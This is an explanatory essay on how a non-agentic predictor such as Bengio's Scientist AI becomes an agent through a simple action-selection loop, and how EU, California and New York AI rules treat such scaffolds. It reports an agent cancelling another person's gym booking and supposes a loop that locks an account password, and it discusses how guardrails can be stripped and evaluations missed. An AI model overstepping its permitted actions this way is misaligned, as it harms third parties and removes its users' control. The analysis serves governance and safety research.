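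Suppose Martin replaces his language model with such a predictor. It will never output "order 16 boxes from Harlow", but it can estimate how likely he is to have 20 boxes of tea by Saturday if he places that order. A few lines of code turn such estimates into orders.

### Choosing an action by comparing forecasts

The new program has a list of possible actions. For each action, it asks the predictor for the probability that Martin will reach his goal, given the record so far and that action. Then it carries out the action with the highest probability:

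*a*\* = argmax *P*(goal | history, *a*)

Here "argmax" means the action *a* that makes the probability largest. In pseudocode:

```
repeat up to 30 times:
    for each action in list_of_actions:
        score[action] = predict(goal, given record + action)
    best   = the action with the highest score
    result = carry_out(best)
    add best and result to record
```

On Wednesday the shop is 16 boxes short, and the list contains three actions:

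| Action | Probability of reaching the goal | After Pell's rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Order 16 boxes from Harlow | 62% | 60% |
| Order 16 boxes from Pell | 91% | 4% |
| Wait until tomorrow | 35% | 30% |

The program orders from Pell, but Pell's website rejects the order because the warehouse is closed for stocktaking. The program adds the rejection to the record and submits the same three questions again. This time Harlow has the highest score, so the program orders from Harlow.

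None of the six answers is a recommendation. The preference for a full shelf comes from the goal and the word "highest" in the code. If Martin's rival changed "highest" to "lowest", the program would use the same weights to try to keep the shelf empty.

The program needs a prediction of what would happen if Martin ordered from Pell, which can differ from what usually happens when he does. Suppose that for years he has ordered from Pell only when he was almost out of tea. His records would show that an empty shelf often followed an order from Pell, and a predictor that had learned only this correlation would score Pell too low. To choose well, the program needs a predictor that has learned about cause and effect. Scientists need that too, so the improvements that make a predictor more useful for science also make it more useful as part of an agent.

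### The cost of planning ahead

Some goals need several steps. If Martin wants to open a second shop, no single action changes the probability much, so the program has to compare sequences of actions. With ten possible actions at each of four steps, there are 10⁴ = 10,000 sequences. At a tenth of a second per forecast, comparing them all takes about 17 minutes. With ten steps, there are 10 billion sequences, and comparing them would take more than 30 years. There are also more than ten possible actions at a real step, since an email to a landlord could have any wording.

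A generator that proposes actions makes the problem manageable. If it suggests three sensible actions at each step, four steps give only 3⁴ = 81 sequences, which the predictor can judge in about eight seconds. The program can carry out the first step of the best sequence, record the result and plan again. An ordinary language model could make the suggestions. It would only need to include a good action among them, because the predictor evaluates them. As Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2025, an agent doesn't need the best plan, since several plans will usually be good enough.

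Using a generator to propose plans also helps with the predictor's mistakes, which a wide search tends to find. Suppose a program searches 10,000 plans, of which one has a 90% chance of working and the rest are hopeless. If the predictor wrongly gives a score of 95% to one hopeless plan in 1,000, about ten hopeless plans outrank the good one, and the program chooses one of them. So a predictor that is almost always right can still make a poor agent if the search is too wide. If a generator narrows the list to 81 plans that include the good one, there is a 92% chance that no hopeless plan outranks it.

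### AIXI, the classical case

The idea of combining a predictor with a search over actions is much older than today's models. Its best-known mathematical form is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000.

AIXI starts from Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. The method considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives a program *L* bits long a weight of 1/2*ᴸ*, so shorter programs count for more. The forecast is a weighted average of these programs' predictions. Suppose only two programs fit the data, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, a ratio of 4 to 1. If their predictions for what comes next differ, the shorter program's prediction gets a probability of 80%.

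Solomonoff induction has no goal and takes no actions. Given enough data, its forecasts approach the true probabilities for any process a computer could simulate, so in theory it is an extremely powerful predictor.

Hutter changed the programs so that they take an agent's actions as input and output a reward, a number that says how well things are going, along with each observation. He then added a search for the action with the highest expected total reward. Looking two steps ahead, the rule is

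*a*₁\* = argmax Σ *P*(*x*₁ | *a*₁) · max Σ *P*(*x*₂ | *a*₁, *x*₁, *a*₂) · (*r*₁ + *r*₂)

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are what the agent might observe after each action, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rewards. The sums average over the possible observations, and the "max" picks the best second action for each result of the first. AIXI can therefore plan to order from Pell and turn to Harlow only if Pell refuses. This flexibility makes the search larger. With ten actions and two possible results at each of four steps, there are 20⁴ = 160,000 cases to consider instead of 10,000.

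Solomonoff induction supplies all the probabilities in the formula. The reward and the search for its maximum turn the predictor into an agent.

No computer can run AIXI exactly, because that would require checking every possible program. But in 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues published an approximation that combined a simpler predictor with a search that samples possible futures. It learned noughts and crosses and a version of Pac-Man by trial and error, without being told the rules. These are easy games, so the result shows that the construction works but not how capable such agents can become.

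### How Scientist AI would learn

Scientist AI is the most detailed current proposal for a predictor of this kind. It comes from a team led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who founded the non-profit LawZero. The team divides agency into affordances (the actions available to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. Their overview, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), proposes limiting affordances and goal-directedness while pursuing intelligence.

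Affordances and goal-directedness are also what Martin's program adds. Intelligence is the expensive part, and the design puts it in the weights.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe how they would train the system's central part, the Predictor. They worry that an ordinary language model, which learns to continue human writing, also picks up human drives such as self-preservation. The Predictor would instead learn from statements labelled by type. Some are measurements, proofs or the results of computations, but most only record that somebody said something. If Harlow's website claims to sell the cheapest tea in the county, the training data would record that the website made this claim on a certain date, which is true even if the tea is expensive.

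The Predictor would also have to estimate whether Harlow's tea really is the cheapest, because the truth of a claim can help explain why people make it. A second model, the Explainer, would propose unobserved facts of this kind, and the Predictor would give each one a probability.

Training would push these probabilities towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a fixed set of data and a set of starting assumptions. Those assumptions could favour simple explanations, as they do in Solomonoff induction.

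The training must also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that it never favours a Predictor because of the effects of its answers. Suppose a model forecasts that a bank will fail, customers withdraw their money because of the forecast, and the bank fails. Training that rewarded forecasts for coming true would reward this one, and could gradually produce a model that causes events in order to predict them. Under the proposed method, the data are fixed before training begins, so causing the failure brings the Predictor no reward. The failure could enter the data only in a later round of training.

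Bengio and colleagues express this requirement as a symmetry between futures that were equally likely at the start. In one of their examples, a value moves up or down a number line, and the Predictor's published forecasts affect each move. A Predictor that respects the symmetry cannot steer the value to +5 from every starting point, because on the other side of zero it would have to steer equally towards −5. It could still steer the value towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add that the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist.

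### What the proof establishes

The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The definition of "dangerous" assumes a guardrail, which withholds any answer that the Predictor estimates would raise the risk of a specified harm too much. A Predictor is dangerous if its answers, even behind this guardrail, raise the risk of that harm above a set limit, compared with giving no answers at all. In simplified notation, the theorem states that

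*P*(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors by how far their answers are from the Bayesian posterior. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

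The guarantee is strong only if *R* and *C* are small. The argument for a small *R* is that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In the paper's example, the Predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users would take 100 wrong safety judgments for each user. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one Predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000.

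Bengio and colleagues call that calculation illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the example may greatly understate the danger, because a Predictor that consistently underestimated slow psychological harm could make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason.

The case for a small *C* is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal that favours dangerous Predictors. They could still become more common if they happened to share a feature that training does favour. According to the paper, nobody can calculate *R* or *C* directly in practice. The paper also sets requirements for labelling the training data but gives no finished method, and it reports no experiments with a trained Predictor. Its safety argument is therefore conditional, and the design still has to be built and tested.

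Even if every condition holds, the theorem doesn't cover misuse of the Predictor or the safety of agents built with it. Bengio and colleagues write that their guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system". The 2025 paper had already explained how a bad actor could turn Scientist AI into an agent, using the same loop that makes a language model into one. The person would ask it what to do to achieve some goal, and keep feeding it the observations that followed each action.

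### From honest predictor to agent, on purpose

Bengio also wants to build agents from the Predictor. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in April 2026, he explained that an honest predictor can estimate the probability that an action will achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal. Someone can then "produce a policy out of it" (a rule for choosing actions) by asking such questions. This is Martin's formula with one more condition:

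*a*\* = argmax *P*(goal and safety | history, *a*)

Bengio presents this as a route to safe agents. He expects a modified form of training to give the agent guarantees like the Predictor's, but the 2026 paper leaves agents to future work. 80,000 Hours, the careers non-profit that produced the interview, describes the plan as scaffolding that sends the predictor different questions at each stage. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, also put the agency in an external scaffold, which proposes an action, such as installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates whether the patch will fix the fault or interrupt an essential service, and explicit safety criteria then determine whether the action goes ahead.

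A real incident that Lu and Bengio describe shows what the safety condition could do. According to ABC News, an Australian man was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked an OpenClaw agent whether it could move him up. The agent discovered that the booking system would let it cancel other people's reservations, and it removed the person at the front of the queue. The man told it to undo this, but it couldn't. That agent ran on Claude, but suppose a program with a predictor had faced the same choice and received these forecasts:

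| Action | He moves up | He moves up and nobody else loses a place |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel another person's reservation | 97% | 1% |
| Ask the gym to enlarge the class | 15% | 15% |
| Wait for somebody to drop out | 40% | 40% |

The program cancels the reservation if its question to the model covers only the man's goal, but waits if the question also includes the safety condition. Both versions use the same weights, and a user can turn the safer agent into the other one by deleting a few words from the question. Bengio acknowledged the general problem in the interview when he said that somebody who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail.

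A developer could try to prevent this by making the Predictor reject questions about the effects of actions. But Bengio's first use for it is as a guardrail for other companies' agents, and the guardrail has to estimate how likely some harm is if the agent takes a certain action. A user can turn the guardrail into a planner by replacing the harm with a goal and choosing the action with the highest score instead of rejecting it.

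The Predictor might even be able to supply the proposals. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good Predictor would retain the information needed to predict the next word of a text. If they are right, a user could ask it for the most probable next word in a plan written by an experienced shopkeeper, add that word, and repeat until the plan was complete.

### Two different promises

People might take "non-agentic" to mean that no agency arises inside the model, so no hidden goal influences its answers, or that nobody can build an agent from it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the safety paper, claims in its title that the model has no hidden goals, and the proof supports this if its assumptions hold. The proof does not show that nobody can build an agent from the model, and Martin's program shows that someone can if the model forecasts the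 effects of actions well.

It would still be valuable for the predictor to have no hidden goals. Suppose training had accidentally given Martin's predictor the goal of raising Pell's sales. It could understate the chances of every order from Harlow, and the program would keep choosing Pell, although nothing in the code mentioned Pell's sales. If the predictor has no hidden goals, the system's goals are in the code, where an inspector can read them.

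But an honest predictor can still be part of a harmful agent. Suppose one action on Martin's list is to order from Pell and then change the account password so that he can't cancel, and suppose changing the password raises the probability of success from 91% to 93%. The predictor reports both figures, and the program changes the password because that gives the higher probability. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that gaining control and avoiding shutdown help with almost any goal. A search can therefore select such steps even if the predictor has no goal.

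### An agent by choice or by training

Several commenters criticized the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues when a summary was posted on LessWrong. Their comments don't address the later proof, but some apply to any predictor. One commenter imagined an AI that only classifies chess moves by quality. It becomes a chess player, without any change to the model, as soon as somebody uses its classifications to choose moves. The commenter concluded that the paper draws too sharp a line between agents and other systems. The example supports the view that agency belongs to the whole running system, though it doesn't show that the classifier has a goal.

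The same commenter doubted that people can easily avoid creating agents, because an agent might form by accident wherever a predictor's answers regularly lead to actions. Another commenter gave the example of people who ask an oracle what code to put in a robot and then simply install the code it gives them.

The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that if someone asks how to cure cancer, the answer could include building an agent to do it. This is close to Armstrong's argument about tools that recommend their own conversion. The objection applies to a system that composes plans, but a Predictor that only scores statements would need a person or program to propose the plan first.

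The post also argues that a system can't learn what causes what without acting on the world, so Scientist AI would fall behind competitors that experiment. A commenter replied that causes generally come before effects, and that what people write about causes is usually right. Training data can also include the results of experiments people have already run. But if those sources weren't enough, developers would be tempted to train the Predictor on the results of its own actions, and the 2026 paper warns that this would bring back the pressure towards agency that the design is meant to exclude.

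A defender of the approach in the LessWrong discussion accepted that scaffolding could turn a predictor into an agent, but argued that having "the choice not to" makes an important difference. An AI trained for years to raise a company's share price is almost certain to be a powerful agent if it is competent, because training selected it for its effects on the world. An AI trained only on the accuracy of its answers is much less likely to become one unless somebody builds a loop around it.

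The defender added that an agent's outputs are worrying because training selects them to bring about an outcome even if people try to prevent it. Suppose Martin does the opposite of whatever the predictor's figures favour. An honest predictor's figures for the two wholesalers would stay the same. A system trained to increase Pell's sales might start producing figures that favour Harlow, so that Martin would order from Pell.

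This is a good argument for preferring an honest predictor to a system trained to pursue outcomes. A cautious owner can keep the predictor as a tool by not writing the loop, but can't remove a hidden goal so easily. But the defender conceded that a scaffolded feedback loop could in principle produce dangerous agency as easily as long training could.

Anyone who can send the predictor enough questions can also decide whether to build an agent from it. As with Karnofsky's tool, one person's caution does not stop another from adding the loop.

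## Which laws and proposals look only at the model?

The tool-only rules described so far are proposals. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all permit AI that acts on its own, as would SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that European law has no separate category for agents and covers them under its ordinary rules on models and systems. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define an AI model as something that "varies in its level of autonomy", so their definition includes both tools and agents.

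These laws give developers duties such as assessing powerful models, publishing documents about them and reporting serious incidents. But they can still have the same weakness as a weights-only rule. If a duty depends only on how a developer trained the model, a new scaffold can make the model more dangerous without anyone having to assess it again.

Suppose a developer spends $150 million and 2 × 10²⁶ operations (basic calculations) on training a model, enough for all four texts to cover it. The developer releases the model in March and does everything the law requires. In October a small software company rents access to the model, puts it in a new agent loop like Martin's, and sells the result to other shops. The weights have not changed, and the loop used no training computation. Under each text, does anyone now have a duty that they did not have in September?

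The answer depends mainly on what each rule attaches to and which events create a new duty.

| Text | What it attaches to | Main events that create a duty |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, rules for models | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Release of a model, training that passes the threshold, or a decision by the Commission |
| AI Act, rules for systems | AI systems, including agents | Sale or use of a system |
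| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Release of a new or "substantially modified" model, or a serious incident |
| SB 1047 | Models above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million, and their "derivatives" | Start of training, use or release, and a yearly review |

### The AI Act's rules for models

The AI Act regulates models and systems separately. A general-purpose model is one that can do a wide range of tasks competently and that other companies can build into their products. As a rough test, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce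 the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and tampering. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for models since August 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

The Commission concedes that training computation is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. But a developer can estimate it before training begins, while nobody could estimate in advance what every future scaffold will add. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10²⁵ threshold.

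The software company's loop leaves the count at 2 × 10²⁶, so the threshold creates no new duty. The company could still acquire the developer's duties if its loop made it the model's "provider", the Act's word for whoever develops a model or markets it under their own name. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not settle which changes to a model have this effect. The Commission tried to fill the gap in its guidelines, under which someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification makes a "significant change" to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines suggest that a modification does so if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. In the test case, a third is about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations, and the loop used none.

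This threshold would also miss a lot of retraining. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes fallback thresholds for people who can't find out how much computation the original training took. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives the lowest as a third of 10²³ operations. The fine-tuning that turned a Qwen model into a competent agent in the *Kimi-Dev* experiments took roughly 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations, about 200 times less. By this measure, someone could train a model to act as an agent without becoming its provider.

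A company that writes a loop around rented weights very probably does not become the model's provider. The test refers to the *model's* capabilities, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, which it equates with passing the one-third mark. A lawyer could still call a loop a significant change in capabilities, since one loop raised a model's success on the Amazon chip programs more than tenfold. The one-third figure is also only indicative, and the guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

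The developer is in a different position. Anyone who provides a systemic-risk model must continuously assess and reduce its risks throughout the model's lifecycle, which the European Commission takes to include use after release. The October loop therefore doesn't create a new duty for the developer, but it arguably falls under the one the developer already had in March. In practice, though, the developer may not know that the loop exists.

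A Code of Practice sets out measures developers can adopt to show they comply. The European Commission lists several passages in the Code's safety chapter that make a model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents part of risk management. A developer that assessed its model only for answering questions would probably fall short of the Code. The Commission does not specify in this guidance whether the model needs a new assessment when a customer builds a new loop around it.

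A scaffold can also affect a smaller model's legal status. Suppose a developer used only 5 × 10²⁴ operations, which puts its model below the threshold, but the model turns out to be an unusually capable agent when other people run it in loops. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and it says that the model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive. The developer would then have the extra duties from the day it learned of the decision, even though the model's weights had not changed. But this power is discretionary, and the guidance leaves open whether "tool use" includes tools that other companies add.

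### The AI Act's rules for systems

The software company does have duties under the AI Act, because it sells a system. The Commission considers that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system, since it usually has some kind of interface. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes an agent built on another company's model as "two distinct regulatory objects". The developer is responsible for the model and the company that supplies the agent for the agent. The shopkeeper who uses it can have separate duties.

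The company's duties depend on what the agent does. The agent must not manipulate people harmfully or exploit their vulnerabilities. Since 2 August 2026, if the agent interacts with people, the company must also design it so that people are told they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* notes that an agent that interacts only with other machines doesn't need this notice. The shop agent fills in forms on wholesalers' websites, so it probably doesn't need one, but a later version that emailed the wholesalers' sales staff would.

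The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants. These duties begin on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026 on which systems count as high-risk, so the category's exact boundary isn't settled.

If the company put the same weights into a loop that rejected job applicants, these duties would apply to it once they take effect, even though nobody had retrained the model. As written, the rules for systems therefore avoid the weakness of a weights-only rule. They still don't separate agents from tools. A program that scored each applicant in one call and left the decision to a manager would normally be high-risk too, while the agent that orders tea would not be, even if nobody supervised it.

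### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law in September 2025, and its main duties are now in effect, according to the National Law Review. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and amendments to it in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses nearly the same definitions as SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

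Both laws cover "frontier models", which are general models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. They place duties on "frontier developers", who train such models, and more duties on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue.

The software company in the test case has not trained a frontier model, so it has no duties under either law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that a company that only builds applications on other developers' models is not a frontier developer under New York's law.

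On its natural reading, the RAISE Act's disclosure penalty does not cover software companies that run agents, though the wording leaves slight doubt. The penalty is $1,000 a day for "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a large frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, and a company running an agent could be said to operate the model inside it. But the clause refers to disclosure "as required by this section", and the section requires it only of large frontier developers.

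The developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Both laws define "deploy" as making the model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The legislators evidently foresaw scaffolds, but the developer must report when it makes the model available, not each time a customer combines it with other software. The October loop therefore requires no new report.

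The answer is less certain if the developer writes the loop itself and sells the shop agent under its own name. Neither law defines "substantially modified". Their rules for counting training computation mention "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", which suggests changes to the weights. But both laws define an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which could also describe a whole agent. The first reading fits better because both laws identify a frontier model by the computation used to train it, and writing a loop involves no training.

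Large developers mostly decide for themselves when a model has been modified enough to need a new report. They must publish a safety framework that describes how they determine this. A developer would have to report major scaffold changes if its framework counts them, but not if it counts only training.

Some other duties under SB 53 don't depend on a change in the weights. A large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks, normally every three months. If its own engineers ran the model in a new loop, any assessment of that loop would belong in the next summary, but this duty doesn't require the developer to assess every loop separately.

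Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, which both laws define partly by what an agent might do, such as carry out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight". A risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage.

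This duty can apply indirectly to the software company's agent. Both laws exclude harm from a model "in combination with other software" only if the model did not materially contribute to it. If the company's agent caused a disaster and the model materially contributed, the developer would have to report it once it learned of the disaster, so the scaffold would matter legally only after the harm.

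### SB 1047, which named the scaffold

Of these laws and proposals, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) mentions the scaffold most explicitly. The bill passed both chambers in August 2024 but was vetoed. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as defunct in its entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*.

The bill applied to models and to "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies and copies "combined with other software". It also defined "post-training modification" to include giving a model access to tools or data, or integrating it into other software. An agent loop makes this kind of change without altering the weights, so the bill was clearly written with such changes in mind.

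In the test case, the shop agent would probably have counted as a derivative. This is uncertain because the definition requires a "copy" of the model, and the software company only sends calls to a model on the developer's servers. If the company had downloaded the weights, the definition would clearly have applied.

Yet the software company would have owed nothing under the bill's safety rules. They applied to the "developer", meaning whoever first trained the model or later fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. The bill required the original developer to anticipate what others might build. Before training, its safety plan had to describe how it would test for risks from post-training modifications. Before release, it had to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives from causing "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million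 in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

The developer would not have needed a new compliance statement for the October loop, because the bill waived this for derivatives of a model that already had one. It would have had to reconsider its tests and safeguards at its next yearly review. If it had built the shop agent itself, the pre-release duties would probably have applied again before it released the agent, since they covered the release of a model "or covered model derivative". But those duties called for an assessment of the "covered model", so the developer might have argued that its March assessment was enough.

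SB 1047 shows that a legislature can add the scaffold to a definition in a few words, but that doing so doesn't by itself impose any duty on the person who builds the scaffold.

### When developers reassess their own models

Safety frameworks began as voluntary company policies, but they now have legal weight. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. Under the RAISE Act, a large developer that breaks its own framework can be penalized up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations. It therefore matters which events lead a company to reassess a model.

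Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues claim that some form of training usually triggers a new assessment of a model. They accept that companies already test models inside good scaffolds. Google DeepMind's framework calls for "appropriate scaffolding", and OpenAI's calls for "the best presently-available scaffolds". They object to the timing. If new assessments are scheduled around training, nothing prompts one when someone rewrites the scaffold in between. Their argument about frozen weights implies an eventual ceiling on what a model can do, but not that its behaviour stays steady below that ceiling.

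The quoted wording from Google DeepMind supports the claim, because it ties assessment to completing a post-training run (further training after a model has learned from a large body of text). In the test case, no such run takes place in October, so that trigger would give Google DeepMind no reason to assess the model again.

The evidence from Anthropic is weaker. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues quote two triggers. One is a fourfold rise in "Effective Compute", which adjusts training computation for better methods. The other is "six months of accumulated post-training enhancements". Davidson and colleagues, whose survey measured the gains from scaffolds, use "post-training enhancements" to include tools, scaffolds and further training. If Anthropic uses the term the same way, its second trigger would cover new scaffolds, though possibly months late. Very similar triggers appeared in the 2024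 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten, so they may not describe its current practice.

OpenAI's framework contains a clear exception, which the paper acknowledges. It covers "any agentic system" that represents "a substantial increase in the capability frontier", including important agents that OpenAI uses only internally. A new scaffold can meet that description without any training. When a new scaffold raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points, OpenAI could reasonably have asked whether the model with that scaffold needed its own assessment. But OpenAI decides what counts as substantial, and an agent that orders tea would not qualify. The clause also would not give the software company any duties, because OpenAI's framework binds only OpenAI.

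The frameworks also try to allow for future scaffolds with a safety margin. OpenAI treats a single round of tests as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in use. Anthropic, according to the same paper, considers evaluation science too immature to determine how wide the margin should be. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues object that no fixed margin is enough if the scaffold keeps growing between assessments.

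They find a similar gap in Inspect, a program that the UK's AI Security Institute publishes for running such tests. Inspect records the scaffold in detail, including its list of tools, at the start of a test. But an agent with a command line can write itself a new tool during the test. Inspect's basic unit of measurement, a task, does not record whether this has extended what the agent can do, so a tester may not know which scaffold the agent finished with.

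### Wording that reaches the scaffold

The three forms of tool-only rule do worse than most of these texts if they apply only to the model. The October loop does not change the model's training or design, and the model still only returns text. The result under each rule is therefore the same as in September, even though an agent is now spending shopkeepers' money.

Aguirre's proposal differs because it limits systems. Adding a loop makes a system more autonomous, so it can turn a permitted system into a forbidden one. The computing caps he proposes to help enforce the limit wouldn't reveal this change, because an agent that calls the model a few times a day needs very little computation.

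A small change to SB 53 would cover part of the test case. If developers had to publish a report for a new frontier model "or a new agent built from one", the developer would have to publish one for any shop agent it built itself. The software company would still be exempt, because the law puts duties only on those who train frontier models. Covering the company would take a second change that puts a duty on whoever supplies or runs the agent, as the AI Act's rules for systems do. Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, argue for moving oversight in this direction, towards the "orchestration layer" where agents interact.

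Some changes wouldn't need a new statute. The RAISE Act lets the New York office that administers it consider additional reporting requirements, so the office could ask large developers about major new scaffolds. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" every year, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes, and may recommend updates.

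## What can a rule on weights still achieve?

A tool-only rule on weights fails in the October test case because the same weights can answer questions and drive an agent. A regulator could instead limit how capable any model may be, whether it is used as a tool or an agent. That limit would apply to every agent built from the model, to the extent that the frozen-weight ceiling holds. For example, if Martin's model usually gives bad advice after a rejected order, adding a loop only makes a program act on that advice.

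This reply is an objection to the argument's third premise, that the parts a compliant model lacks are cheap. A loop and an order form are cheap to build, but good judgment about the next step comes from training that few companies can afford. On the programs for Amazon's chips, a newer Claude model did far better than an older one that had the same tools.

A capability limit also removes good tools. A model too weak to run a dangerous agent is probably also too weak to give a chemist or a programmer expert advice. Karnofsky hoped for a very capable AI that only advises, and such a limit would forbid it.

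### Aguirre's caps on computation

Nobody can measure a model's capability before it exists, so Aguirre would limit computation instead. No AI output could draw on more than 10²⁷ operations, counting both training and use, and no system could run faster than 10²⁰ operations per second. Developers would have to report anything above 10²⁵ operations or 10¹⁸ per second. When he proposed the cap in March 2025, 10²⁷ was more than anyone had used to train a system.

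The cap on speed hardly restricts a loop. Martin's program needs a few hundred tokens for each order, and a system at the cap could output 50 million tokens per second if it ran a model with a trillion weights, which by a common rule of thumb does about two trillion operations per output token.

Aguirre intends the caps mainly to prevent AI from improving itself until nobody can control it. He concedes that a cap would have to be quite low to prevent less extreme systems that could still do serious damage. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released shortly before his proposal, was within the cap, and METR found that it completed hour-long tasks about half the time when run as an agent.

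Aguirre relies on liability for systems below the caps. Developers of systems high in autonomy, generality and intelligence would have to pay for any harm, even when not at fault. A developer could avoid this by showing that its AI is "passive", meaning very limited in its ability to act alone "even under modest modification". A 100-line loop is a modest modification, so an inspector would have to test the model inside one. Aguirre classes GPT-4 as not strongly autonomous, which fits Auto-GPT's poor results with it.

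The caps become weaker as training becomes more efficient. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general models improved at the same rate, a result that took 10²⁷ operations in 2025 would take about 10²⁵ in 2030 (10²⁷/2.5⁵), and the developer would only have to report it. He accepts that a fixed cap would not be useful for long at that rate, and would let an international agency lower it. But a lower cap would cover more ordinary computers, and their number would grow as chip prices fell.

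Aguirre's way of counting extends his cap beyond the weights of a single model, which rules out some ways of getting around it. If a developer trains a small model on a large one's outputs, the large model's training counts too. If a system combines two models that each took 6 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the total of 1.2 × 10²⁷ breaks the cap, although each model is legal alone.

Skill that comes from outside the model is harder to count. The chess engine that Anna connected to her model can run on a laptop, so it adds almost nothing to the total, even though it supplies nearly all the chess skill. Ten models trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations each would also stay within the cap together, whatever they could do as a group.

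### Models that lack dangerous knowledge

A developer could also limit what a model knows. The extreme case is a narrow model such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. No loop could make AlphaFold organise Ruth's conference. But a general model could call AlphaFold as a tool, and the resulting agent would have the skills of both.

A less extreme option is a general model that lacks knowledge of one dangerous subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights after removing documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their simplest filter removed any document with at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training documents. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

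The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens about the missing topics. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. About 400 million tokens of recordings had turned an ordinary Qwen model into a competent agent, so missing facts may be harder to restore than missing agent training, although the two experiments used different models and tests. The 300 million tokens were less than a thousandth of the filtered models' original training data, so more fine-tuning might still restore the knowledge.

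However, the filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, for example because a search tool had found it. Another kind of training, which disrupts a model's processing of harmful material, gave some protection, but none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning and search together. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes a different method that concentrates unwanted knowledge in one part of the network so that developers can remove it. The paper predicts that this method will have the same weakness.

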